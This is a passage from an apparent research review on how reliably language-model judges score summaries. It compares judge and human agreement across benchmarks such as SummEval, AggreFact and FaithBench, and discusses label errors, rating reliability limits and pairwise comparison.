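Printed and weighted scores can look very different, as they do for fluency in SummEval. The median of the experts' three ratings was 5 for 86% of the 1,600 summaries. Gemma 3, one of the judges that Haldar and colleagues tested, matched that median only 13% of the time, usually because it scored lower. With its weighted averages rounded to whole numbers, agreement was −0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance. Left unrounded, the averages had a Kendall correlation of 0.25 with the experts' ratings. Gemma 3 was far too harsh, but it had a modest ability to rank the summaries. That correlation covers all 16 systems together, so it may come mainly from telling weak systems from strong ones.

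Weighting scores by probability can also make a judge much worse. Girrbach and colleagues had judges score 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with GPT-5 Mini's. Weighting raised Llama 3.3 70B's correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 0.40 to −0.15. A simple classifier trained on Qwen3's internal activity reached 0.46, so the model held useful information about the answers that its probabilities didn't reflect.

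### Comparing two texts side by side

Landesberg also showed GPT-5 both answers together and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9%. These pairs included 3,662 that GPT-5 had scored equal although the dataset's reference scores differed. When it saw those answers side by side, it almost always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. It could evidently tell most of these answers apart, even though it had given them equal scores. GPT-4 may also be able to tell apart summaries that it scores equal for relevance, though GPT-5 is a much stronger model and was judging chatbot answers rather than summaries.

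Across the whole test, accuracy rose from 66% for answers with the smallest gaps in reference score to 94% for those with the largest. Good summaries mostly differ by small gaps, so they would benefit least from this increase.

Other studies found less benefit. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared two passages found by a search engine and could call a tie. They often missed a difference in relevance, calling a tie in about 24% to 45% of cases, and more often when the passages were closer in relevance. They chose the worse passage much less often. Gemma, for instance, chose the better passage in 50% of cases, called a tie in 44% and chose the worse passage in 6%.

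Forcing a judge to choose doesn't supply the missing information either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average. When it had to pick a winner, its choice changed from one run to the next on many questions with almost equal scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found that two judges ranked descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them, but both methods were close to chance when the true outcomes were nearly equal.

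### Dividing the decline between the three views

The second view best explains ChatGPT's decline on consistency and fluency. The decline occurs where the experts' ratings reach the top of the scale, and on consistency the older metrics decline there too. The third view explains why GPT-4 still showed some agreement with the experts on the best systems' consistency when ChatGPT showed none, though only a handful of marked-down summaries support this. The first view is right that GPT-4's relevance scores don't distinguish between good summaries that the experts rated differently. It may be wrong about the reason, because GPT-4 often gives full marks, which could hide differences it detected. ChatGPT's smaller decline on relevance fits any of the three views.

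The test comparing pairs of good summaries with pairs of poor ones, with equal gaps in quality, could answer most of the remaining questions. It would need summaries from both strong and weak systems. Raters would also need a way to record differences between excellent summaries, such as choosing between two or using a longer scale. One group of raters should select the pairs and another should measure the gaps, so that rating errors aren't mistaken for real differences.

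Several judges, from weak to strong, would then choose the better summary in each pair. They should do this once by scoring the summaries separately, using the probabilities where possible, and once by comparing them side by side in both orders. About 320 pairs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 76% to 66%.

The experiment should also have people do the judge's task, in case the good pairs are harder for everyone. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows one way to do this. It sorted texts by how closely the human raters agreed, then compared the judge with a rater whose scores were left out of the standard. On summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo matched the standard significantly less well than that rater did, even on the texts where people agreed most.

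If the judges are equally accurate on good and poor pairs, that would favour the second view. If every judge does worse on the good pairs but the left-out raters don't, the first view is right. If only the weaker judges do worse, the third view is right. A judge that does worse on good pairs when it scores summaries separately, but not when it compares them side by side, can tell good summaries apart and needs only a better way to report its judgements.

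## Have stronger judges kept up with better summaries?

Judges and summarization systems have both improved since the 2023 study. Newer judges have kept up if they catch as large a share of the faults in new summaries as earlier judges caught in old ones. To measure that, a study has to vary either the summaries or the judge while keeping the other the same. Many studies change both at once, along with the articles and raters.

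Most of the evidence concerns consistency, because people can check a claim against the article. Researchers usually ask the judge whether a summary contains an unsupported claim, known as a hallucination, and report the judge's balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of sound summaries it passes and the share of faulty ones it catches, so guessing gives 50%.

Unlike a correlation, balanced accuracy doesn't fall merely because faults become rarer. A judge that flags 60% of faulty summaries and 20% of sound ones has a balanced accuracy of 70%, however many of the summaries are faulty. A fall in balanced accuracy must therefore have another cause, such as subtler faults or mistakes in the human labels.

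### Old and new systems in AggreFact

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine sets of human labels into a collection called AggreFact and sorted the summaries into three groups by the kind of system that wrote them. The old group includes Pointer Generator and Bottom-Up. The middle group contains early systems built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The recent group consists of BART, Pegasus and T5.

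The researchers tested five trained metrics and four ways of prompting ChatGPT. For scorers that produced a number instead of a verdict, they chose a separate cut-off for each dataset and each group of systems, so that a general rise in scores would not count against those scorers. The next table shows averages of their published results. XSum is a collection of news stories with one-sentence summaries.

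| Articles and scorers | Old systems | Early transformers | Recent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, trained metrics | 74% | 70% | 64% |
| CNN/DailyMail, ChatGPT | 71% | 64% | 55% |
| XSum, trained metrics | 60% | 59% | 63% |
| XSum, ChatGPT | 56% | 67% | 57% |

(The XSum averages leave out one metric that had trained on some of the same labels.)

On CNN/DailyMail, all nine scorers did worse on summaries from recent systems than on those from older ones. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the obvious errors that older systems made, such as repetition. The scorers showed no such decline on XSum, perhaps because summaries of its stories tend to contain more errors.

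The scorers stayed the same while the summaries changed, which is the right design for this question. But different raters had labelled different parts of the collection, so the labels changed too. The result is also not independent of the 2023 study, because SummEval is one of the nine datasets. Much of the decline in SummEval depends on three systems, BART, Pegasus and T5.

### Summaries chosen because detectors disagreed

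AggreFact contains no summaries by large chat models. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains summaries by ten such models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Eleven people labelled 660 summaries of 66 passages. The best of the 12 detectors tested, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-4o had 56%.

Those figures are low largely because of how the researchers chose the passages. They ran five detectors on a larger set of summaries and kept passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. When five detectors split three to two on a yes-or-no question, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on that summary has to be 40% or 60%, however accurate they are on other summaries. The five detectors' balanced accuracies on FaithBench average 51%.

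The seven detectors that weren't used in the selection did little better, averaging 54%. But several of them are closely related to the five that were, and probably make mistakes on the same summaries. Bao and colleagues warn that the results hold only for these hard cases. FaithBench differs from AggreFact in its systems, detectors and the difficulty of its summaries, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of summary quality.

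### The same judges on four sets of summaries

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, allows a fairer comparison. It tests the same judges on AggreFact's recent group, two sets of summaries by early chat models, and FaithBench. The table gives balanced accuracy with one of the paper's prompts, which asks for step-by-step reasoning.

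| Judge | BART, Pegasus and T5 | GPT-4, Llama 2 and others, news | GPT-3.5, Vicuna and others, meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 85% | 82% | 63% |
| o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 76% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 81% | 74% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 81% | 83% | 58% |

Newer summaries alone did not produce a large drop in the judges' performance. All four did at least as well on the chat models' news summaries as on those of BART, Pegasus and T5. On the meeting summaries, two did better and two did worse. The only large drop, of 18 to 20 percentage points, was on FaithBench. o3-mini was not used to choose FaithBench's passages, so its drop can't come from selecting cases it was unsure about, but the passages were still ones that other detectors had found hard.

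The first column also shows how much judges had improved. ChatGPT, using a step-by-step prompt from the same earlier paper, had a balanced accuracy of 50% for CNN/DailyMail and 56% for XSum on the recent systems in AggreFact, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o, with a slightly altered prompt, reached 80% on the same kinds of summary. This supports the third view more strongly than the handful of low scores GPT-4 gave in SummEval.

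For each FaithBench summary, Tamber and colleagues then showed the judge the other nine summaries of the same passage, with the faults that people had marked in them. The balanced accuracy of o3-mini rose to 84%, from 69% with the best ordinary prompt. Extra examples mainly helped it catch more faults. It may have learned what the raters counted as a fault, or it may have recognised a mistake that several systems had made about the same passage. The method needs human-labelled summaries of every passage, so it can't replace human raters on new ones.

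### Wrong labels matter more when faults are rare

Some of a judge's apparent errors are errors by the people who labelled the summaries. Suppose raters catch every real fault but wrongly flag 2% of sound summaries. If 500 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, the raters flag those 500 and 10 sound ones, so a perfect judge appears to miss 10 faults. Its measured balanced accuracy is 99%. If only 50 are faulty, the raters flag those 50 and 19 sound ones, and the same judge appears to miss 19 faults. Its measured balanced accuracy drops to 86%, although neither the judge nor the raters have changed.

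Existing labels contain enough mistakes for this to matter. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) ran four models on 1,749 examples from 14 collections, including AggreFact. People then rechecked 344 examples in which a model had disagreed with the human label and other models had found its reasoning sound. The label was wrong in 117 cases, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in the other 68.

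Among the CNN/DailyMail examples from AggreFact, 47 were labeled "not attributable", meaning that the article didn't support them. After the corrections, only 21 were. Across all the collections, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76 to 86 out of 100, and OpenAI o1's rose from 73 to 85. The corrected labels probably overstate the judges' accuracy somewhat, because Seo and colleagues rechecked an example only if a model's judgment differed from its label, so they would have missed any mistake that the models shared with the raters.

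SummEval has the same problem. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 1,600 summaries for unsupported claims. They counted a summary as consistent only if all three experts had given it 5 out of 5. GPT-5 Mini matched these labels 88.7% of the time and Gemini 86.9%, only modestly better than the 81.6% a judge would have scored by calling every summary consistent.

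Two of the researchers then reviewed 100 of the 242 summaries on which the models and the label did not all agree. For 34 of these, every expert had given full marks but both models reported an unsupported claim. The reviewers agreed with the models all 34 times. They had read the models' reasons first, which may have swayed them, but a quoted claim is fairly easy to check. Some of the full marks that the experts gave the best systems may therefore be wrong. A judge that correctly marked down one of those summaries would have agreed less with the experts.

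These newer judges scored old summaries, and Atasoy and colleagues did not report accuracy for each system, so their results don't show whether judges are still less reliable on the best systems.

The label often depends on how much the reader knows. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected a sixth green jacket, and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary's claim is true, but only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket can infer it from the article. In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues labelled such additions "benign" and counted them as consistent, but counted "questionable" passages as faults. Tamber and colleagues left out both kinds. With nearly the same prompt, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 56% under Bao and colleagues' scheme and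 63% under Tamber and colleagues', though the two studies also combined the raters' labels differently.

### Recent judges on recent summaries

Ding and colleagues built VeriGray by adding new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B to FaithBench's passages. Two people labelled all 2,044 sentences in the collection. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences contradicted the passage or had no support in it or elsewhere. Across the systems, an average of 9% of sentences needed outside knowledge to verify. Automatic methods had particular trouble recognising these sentences and ambiguous ones.

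VeriGray includes new summaries whether or not detectors disagreed about them, which removes part of FaithBench's selection. But the passages had already proved difficult, and some were written to trick models into mixing up two people. VeriGray therefore changes the systems that write the summaries but keeps much of the difficulty, so we can't use it to tell how well judges do on ordinary articles.

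*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of recent systems. It covers 28 systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1,800 conversations, from short customer-service chats to meetings and screenplays of up to about 32,000 tokens (word fragments). To test the judges, six graduate students labelled material from 120 of the summaries. Three of them checked 2,625 separate claims against the conversations, and seven models did the same.

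| Judge | Balanced accuracy on claims |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% |
| GLM-4.7 | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 77% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 75% |

Every judge checked the same claims, so the differences in accuracy come from the judges. The best judge was ten points more accurate than GPT-4o, but newer judges aren't necessarily better, since three models released after GPT-4o were slightly less accurate than it was.

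Even a balanced accuracy of 87% may not be enough to judge the best systems reliably. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated between 91% and 96% of each system's claims as supported. Suppose a judge catches 79% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, which gives that balanced accuracy. In 1,000 claims by a weak system, 400 of them false, it raises 346 flags, of which 30 are mistaken. In 1,000 claims by a strong system, 40 of them false, it raises about 80 flags, of which 48 are mistaken. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but most of its flags on the strong system are wrong. As systems improve, a judge must wrongly flag a smaller share of true claims to keep its flags as reliable as before.

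Zhou, Li and colleagues report the judges' accuracy only for all systems and types of conversation combined. That figure can't show why DeepSeek-V3.2, as a judge, found fewer unsupported claims in summaries of meetings than in summaries of everyday chats. The systems may have been more careful with meetings, or the judge may have missed more errors when it had ten thousand tokens to search. The researchers also left out fluency and coherence, reasoning that current models do well on both.

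### Stories and books

Stories are harder to check than news because a summary often states what a character felt or intended, which the text may only imply. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected language models' summaries of short stories, with explanations of the errors in them. No automatic method they tested had a balanced accuracy above 70%. Several human readers could also agree that a summary was accurate when it contained an error that was obvious once someone pointed it out.

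Some of these disputes have no right answer. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) labelled whether claims from the same collection were matters of interpretation, and rewrote doubtful ones to make them less doubtful. Readers agreed more about the rewritten claims and preferred them to the originals 77% of the time. A judge that rejects a subjective claim may have interpreted the story differently from the raters rather than made a mistake.

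Length makes summaries of whole books harder to check. *FABLES* (2024) had judges check claims from book summaries against the full text, in very long sections. On summaries by the open model Mixtral, GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 score of 0.95 for recognising accurate claims but only 0.44 for inaccurate ones. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.96 and 0.65. Both checked the same claims from the same books, so the gap between 0.44 and 0.65 reflects a difference between the judges. Both are 2024 models, and none of the studies reviewed here tests newer judges on these two collections.

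### Completeness, conciseness and a second language

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers completeness and conciseness as well as consistency. Its dataset, MSumBench, has 150 documents from six domains (news, government reports, medical papers, bookings, meetings and interviews) in English and Chinese. Eight systems summarised the English versions, and seven of them also summarised the Chinese. People checked each summary sentence for errors and recorded which of the document's key facts the summary contained. Completeness is the share of key facts covered, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact. The table shows the Pearson correlation between four judges' scores and the human scores, with English before the slash and Chinese after it.

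| Judge | Consistency | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

No judge was best throughout. All four agreed less with people about consistency in Chinese than in English. Min and colleagues also gave each judge a stability score, which is higher when the judge's agreement with people varies less from one domain to another. The scores ranged from 86 to 88 in English and from 75 to 86 in Chinese.

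These correlations are higher than ChatGPT's on SummEval, but one very weak system, mT5, probably accounts for part of the difference. Its English summaries averaged 12% for consistency, while the other seven systems averaged 85%. Suppose scores within each system had a standard deviation of 30 points. A judge that gave all of mT5's summaries one low score and all the others one high score would then have a correlation of about 0.63 with human scores, even though it couldn't tell the other seven systems' summaries apart.

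Min and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.71 between how well a model summarises and how well it judges, which would support the third view. They conclude that improving a model at one task can also improve it at the other. But the correlation is based on only eight data points, one for each of four models in English and in Chinese. Recalculating it from the published averages gives the same 0.71, and leaving out Llama 3.1 in Chinese reduces it to about 0.19. Llama was the weakest of the four models at both tasks in Chinese.

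MSumBench could support a new version of the 2023 test because it has 150 human-scored English summaries from each system. However, Min and colleagues published agreement for all the systems combined, not for each one. Zhou, Li and colleagues checked their judges on 120 summaries from 20 systems, and about six per system is too few to measure agreement within a system. None of the studies reviewed here has repeated the meta-correlation with current judges and summaries, so it is unknown whether the decline that ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed would appear with them.

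### Hard pairs outside summarization

Tests on other kinds of text include more recent judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models, some released as late as March 2026. Its test collections include MT-Bench, which records which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs labelled by correctness rather than taste.

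Norman and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
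| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Kappa on JudgeBench nearly doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 but hardly changed on MT-Bench. Every judge scored the same pairs, so the rise on JudgeBench reflects real progress on hard questions with a correct answer. If summaries follow the same pattern, judges should have improved more at scoring consistency than at scoring relevance or coherence, where people's preferences are the only standard.

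The consistency of the verdicts also varied with difficulty. Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice in 8% of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers swapped places, and in 25% of pairs in JudgeBench, the harder collection. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often on JudgeBench, which fits the third view. But the two collections also differ in subject matter and type of label, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in several models, which may have held them back.

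Recent judges did much worse at scoring long research reports. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) used an editing model to plant a single flaw in each of 200 reports by AI research agents. Judges then scored the original and the flawed version separately. GPT-5.3-Codex gave the original the higher score 47.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.7 35%.

A tie counts as a failure, so guessing isn't the right baseline here. A judge that gave both versions full marks every time would score zero, even if it had noticed every flaw and thought it too small to lower the mark. The low figures may therefore come partly from the same bunching of scores that affected GPT-4 on relevance. *Time to REFLECT* tested different judges on the same reports, but it had no matching set of poor reports. Planting the same flaws in weak reports would show whether judges find them harder to detect in good writing.

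## Can people themselves tell good summaries apart?

All three views treat the human ratings as correct. But if people can't tell a good summary from a slightly better one, their ratings of the best systems are mostly noise, and a judge whose scores differ from those ratings isn't necessarily wrong.

### One judge, two panels

Most studies that use SummEval compare judges only with its panel of three experts. Narayanan also compared a judge with the panel of five crowdworkers who rated the same summaries. The table gives Pearson correlations over all the summaries for the study's largest judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

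| Dimension | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge's scores agree fairly well with the experts' ratings but hardly at all with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings predict the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores do, so a lack of skill in the judge doesn't explain the difference. The largest Qwen2.5 model agreed with the experts far more closely than the smallest did, but average agreement with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size. *Rating Roulette* (2025), using a different measure, found somewhat more agreement between the two panels, but still no more than 0.25.

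The crowdworkers agreed with one another more than they should have if they had simply been careless. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement within each panel with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Alpha was 0.49 for the crowdworkers and 0.41 for the experts in their first round. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 only in the second round, when they could see one another's scores.

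### What the ratings depend on

Narayanan also calculated how much of the variation in each set of ratings comes from differences between systems, and how much from differences between articles. The measure is η², the share of the total variance that lies between the averages of the groups:

η² = Σ n(g) · (x̄(g) − x̄)² / Σ (x − x̄)²,

where n(g) is the number of summaries in group g, x̄(g) is their average rating and x̄ is the average over all summaries. Group averages differ a little by luck, so even random ratings give a value above zero.

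| Ratings | Share explained by the system | Share explained by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 6% |
| Experts | 18% to 34% | 5% to 23% |
| Crowdworkers | 1% | 11% to 16% |
| Largest judge | 32% to 45% | 13% to 18% |

The crowdworkers gave all 16 systems nearly the same average score, although some repeated words or invented facts. Their ratings therefore can't serve as a standard for ranking systems.

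It is unclear what the crowdworkers' ratings measure. Which article was summarized explains only slightly more of the variation in the ratings than chance would, so most of what the crowdworkers agreed about must be specific to individual summaries. Yet it has almost nothing to do with the experts' ratings of the same summaries. Narayanan found that neither the length of the summaries nor a general impression of their quality accounts for it. The same pattern would appear if someone had attached the crowdworkers' ratings to the wrong summaries of the right article in the original data. The crowdworkers would still agree with one another, but their ratings would no longer be related to which system wrote each summary or to the experts' ratings. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

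The comparison is also hard to repeat. Of the 13 collections Narayanan checked, only SummEval had separate ratings from two panels in enough detail. The panels followed different procedures, so the results don't show that experts in general are better raters than crowdworkers.

### The highest agreement a panel allows

Even a perfect judge can't correlate perfectly with a panel whose ratings contain errors. The limit depends on the panel's reliability, which is the correlation you would expect between its average ratings and those of a second, similar panel. In the noise model used for the second view, reliability is

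R = var(T) / (var(T) + var(h)),

where var(T) is the variance of true quality and var(h) the variance of the errors in the panel's averages. A perfect judge makes no errors, so its agreement with the panel is var(T) / √(var(T) · (var(T) + var(h))), which simplifies to √R. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derived this limit without assuming that people's errors are equally large for every item. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives an equivalent limit, and adds that a scorer close to it probably has little real room for improvement, even if its correlation is well below 1.

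Averaging over more raters makes a panel more reliable. If one rater has a reliability of R₁, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of k raters as

Rₖ = k · R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · R₁).

For coherence, Narayanan estimated the reliability of a single expert at 0.559. Three experts together therefore have a reliability of (3 × 0.559) / (1 + 2 × 0.559), or 0.79, and the highest correlation a judge could reach with them is √0.79, or 0.89. The limits for the other dimensions range from 0.85 for relevance to 0.98 for consistency.

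The crowdworkers' limit is about 0.91 on every dimension, which is excellent by this test, yet their ratings can't separate the best system from the worst. Reliability shows that raters agree with one another, but they can agree while judging the wrong thing.

The experts' limits are probably too high, because the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that each rater's errors are independent. An expert who changes a score after seeing two colleagues' scores may be correcting a mistake or just copying them, and measured reliability rises either way. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports a similar rise between two rounds of rating, from an alpha of 0.70 to 0.86, and attributes part of it to clearer guidelines.

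A larger problem for judging the best systems is that reliability measured over all summaries doesn't apply to the good ones alone. Suppose the experts' errors stay the same size but the spread of true coherence is half as large among the best systems' summaries. Its variance is then a quarter of what it was, so reliability drops from 0.79 to 0.49 and the limit from 0.89 to 0.70. Narayanan's figures cover all 16 systems together, so they can't be used to work out the limit for BART or Pegasus alone.

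Cumlin gives a real example from recordings of speech, each rated by five people. The limit was 0.95 for the whole collection but 0.82 for clean recordings. The correlation between an automatic scorer and the human ratings fell further, from 0.87 to 0.62. A narrow range of quality lowers the scorer's correlation as well as the limit. If people's errors were equally large in both sets, the two limits imply that the spread of true quality among the clean recordings was a little under half the overall spread. In the noise model, a scorer whose own errors hadn't changed would then have a correlation of about 0.58 on the clean recordings. The actual correlation was slightly higher, so these results don't suggest that the scorer was worse at judging clean recordings.

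### Do people agree less about better summaries?

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts and paid people to choose the better of two summaries. For one analysis, both summaries in every pair came from the same model, so raters couldn't rely on differences between systems. The researchers also had a reward model, a metric trained to predict people's choices, compare the same kinds of pairs. Guessing would give 50% agreement, and the figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

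| System that wrote both summaries | Two people agree | Reward model and a person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on example summaries | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 |
| Larger model trained on example summaries | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 |
| Larger model also trained on people's preferences | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| Larger model trained on example news summaries | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 66.5% ± 1.3 |

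The model trained on preferences wrote the best summaries of Reddit posts. In a separate test, people gave its summaries 7 out of 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the larger model trained only on examples. People also agreed with each other least about its summaries, but the drop of 10 percentage points is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

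The reward model's agreement with people fell from 70% to 62% between the same two systems, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. This drop alone doesn't show that the reward model was worse at judging good summaries, because in every row it agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. The better system's summaries may have been harder for anyone to compare. Their quality may not be the only reason, because the researchers had trained the best system to score well with a reward model, and such training can also make a system's outputs more alike.

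Agreement of 60% sounds close to guessing, but it may still reflect some skill. Suppose one summary in each pair really is better, and two raters independently pick it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 71% implies that each rater picks the better summary 82% of the time, and agreement of 60% implies 73%. These are upper estimates, since some pairs are harder than others. If each rater is right 73% of the time, the majority of three would be right 82% of the time, as often as one rater on the easier pairs. A larger panel could therefore make up for the difficulty of comparing good summaries, provided that one of them is better.

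*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorted the SummEval summaries by how much the experts agreed on them. Even in the released ratings, all three experts gave the same score to only 12% of summaries for coherence and 14% for relevance. On relevance, the Spearman correlation between one judge, Mistral Large, and the experts' median was 0.71 where the experts were unanimous and 0.42 where they gave three different scores. Two other judges showed the same pattern. Many of the judges' apparent errors on relevance therefore involve summaries that the experts disagreed about. For coherence, the difference was small (0.62 against 0.57).

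Some of the difference on relevance may be another effect of range. People tend to agree most about scores at either end of the scale, and a set that mixes very good and very bad summaries is easy to rank.

Elangovan and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion about judges, arguing that disputed ratings make them seem as good as people. Measured by alpha, Mistral Large agreed with the experts' median on relevance almost as well as the experts agreed with one another (0.38 against 0.40). Where the experts were unanimous, its alpha was only 0.43, while theirs was 1. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage, though, because selecting unanimous summaries guarantees that the experts agree perfectly.

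The pattern also appears outside summarization. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models sorted texts into categories. The models agreed with a person's choice about 89% of the time when two other people had agreed with each other about the text, and 66% of the time when those two had disagreed.

### Differences that people miss

Low agreement among people can mean that one summary is better and some raters didn't notice, or that neither is better. A sufficiently careful judge could outdo the panel in the first case but not in the second, because there would be no difference to find.

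A post used by Stiennon and colleagues shows both possibilities. A woman complains that her boyfriend plays a video game for at least two hours a day, and all day at weekends if he can. Four summaries of this post received 7 out of 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. One says he is "playing DOTA all day", which isn't what she wrote about weekdays, so the rater either missed the exaggeration or forgave it. Another says he "games whenever he can", and a third says he plays "for hours on end". Nothing in the post seems to make either of those two phrases better than the other.

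People appear to miss errors often. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same summaries written by language models. In one set of summaries, one group marked 176 errors and the other 154, but the overlap was small, with an F1 score of 0.34 on the more generous of two measures. Newer judges also found unsupported claims in SummEval summaries that every expert had given full marks, which suggests that the experts missed errors too.

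Narrower questions help people agree. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) introduced RoSE, a collection that replaces scores from 1 to 5 with simple checks. The researchers split each reference summary into small facts, called atomic content units. In the swimming pool example, these might be "the council closed the pool", "the pool will stay closed until May" and "the roof was rusty". Crowdworkers then marked which facts appeared in each system's summary, and the summary's score was the share of facts they found in it. A summary with two of the three facts would score 0.67.

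Across RoSE, alpha for these checks of individual facts was about 0.75. When crowdworkers instead rated summaries by 12 strong news summarization systems from 1 to 5 on how well they covered the article's important information, alpha was 0.22. Since people can agree about individual facts, their disagreement about the overall score doesn't show that the summaries are equally good. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) found similarly high agreement, an alpha of 0.79, when people compared answers with a correct reference answer.

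However, the fact checks in RoSE measure how much of the reference a summary contains, so greater agreement between raters is of little use when the reference is poor, as it often is in CNN/DailyMail. Among the 12 systems, average scores from the fact checks, adjusted for length, had almost no correlation (−0.09) with average scores for coverage of the article. In a smaller comparison of four systems, GPT-3 ranked first for coverage of the article and last for coverage of the facts in the reference.

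Even these checks need many summaries to tell similar systems apart. Liu and colleagues estimated that, for two systems whose ROUGE-1 recall differed by one or two points, a test would detect the difference about 20% of the time with 100 articles and about 50% of the time with 500.

People who check facts may also turn to language models for help. In the study of conversation summaries that also tested judges, Zhou and colleagues let annotators consult models on difficult cases, but required them to look at the verdicts of at least three models before deciding for themselves. This could help annotators notice errors, but the labels for the hardest claims may then partly reflect the models' verdicts, which would make the judges look more accurate than they are.

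### When neither summary is better

Some disagreement is a matter of taste. Liu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the summaries without seeing the articles. The systems' average scores from these ratings correlated at 0.93 with their scores for coverage of the article, and both were higher for systems that wrote longer summaries. In a small follow-up with four raters, a rater's coverage scores correlated more closely with their own scores without the article (0.40) than with other raters' coverage scores (0.19). A reader who likes detail and one who likes brevity may rank two accurate summaries differently without either being wrong.

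Two summaries can also differ clearly on each dimension without either being better overall. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) had people compare summaries by a person and five current models without knowing who wrote each one. They preferred the human summary to each model's between 66% and 90% of the time, so people can still tell some good summaries apart. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher out of 5 for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT's and Claude's for coherence. Which summary a reader prefers depends on how much they value each quality. The result also depends on who wrote the human summaries and how researchers score them. When Zhou and colleagues counted key facts, the human reference summaries of meetings contained only 15% of them and did worse overall than even the weakest model's.

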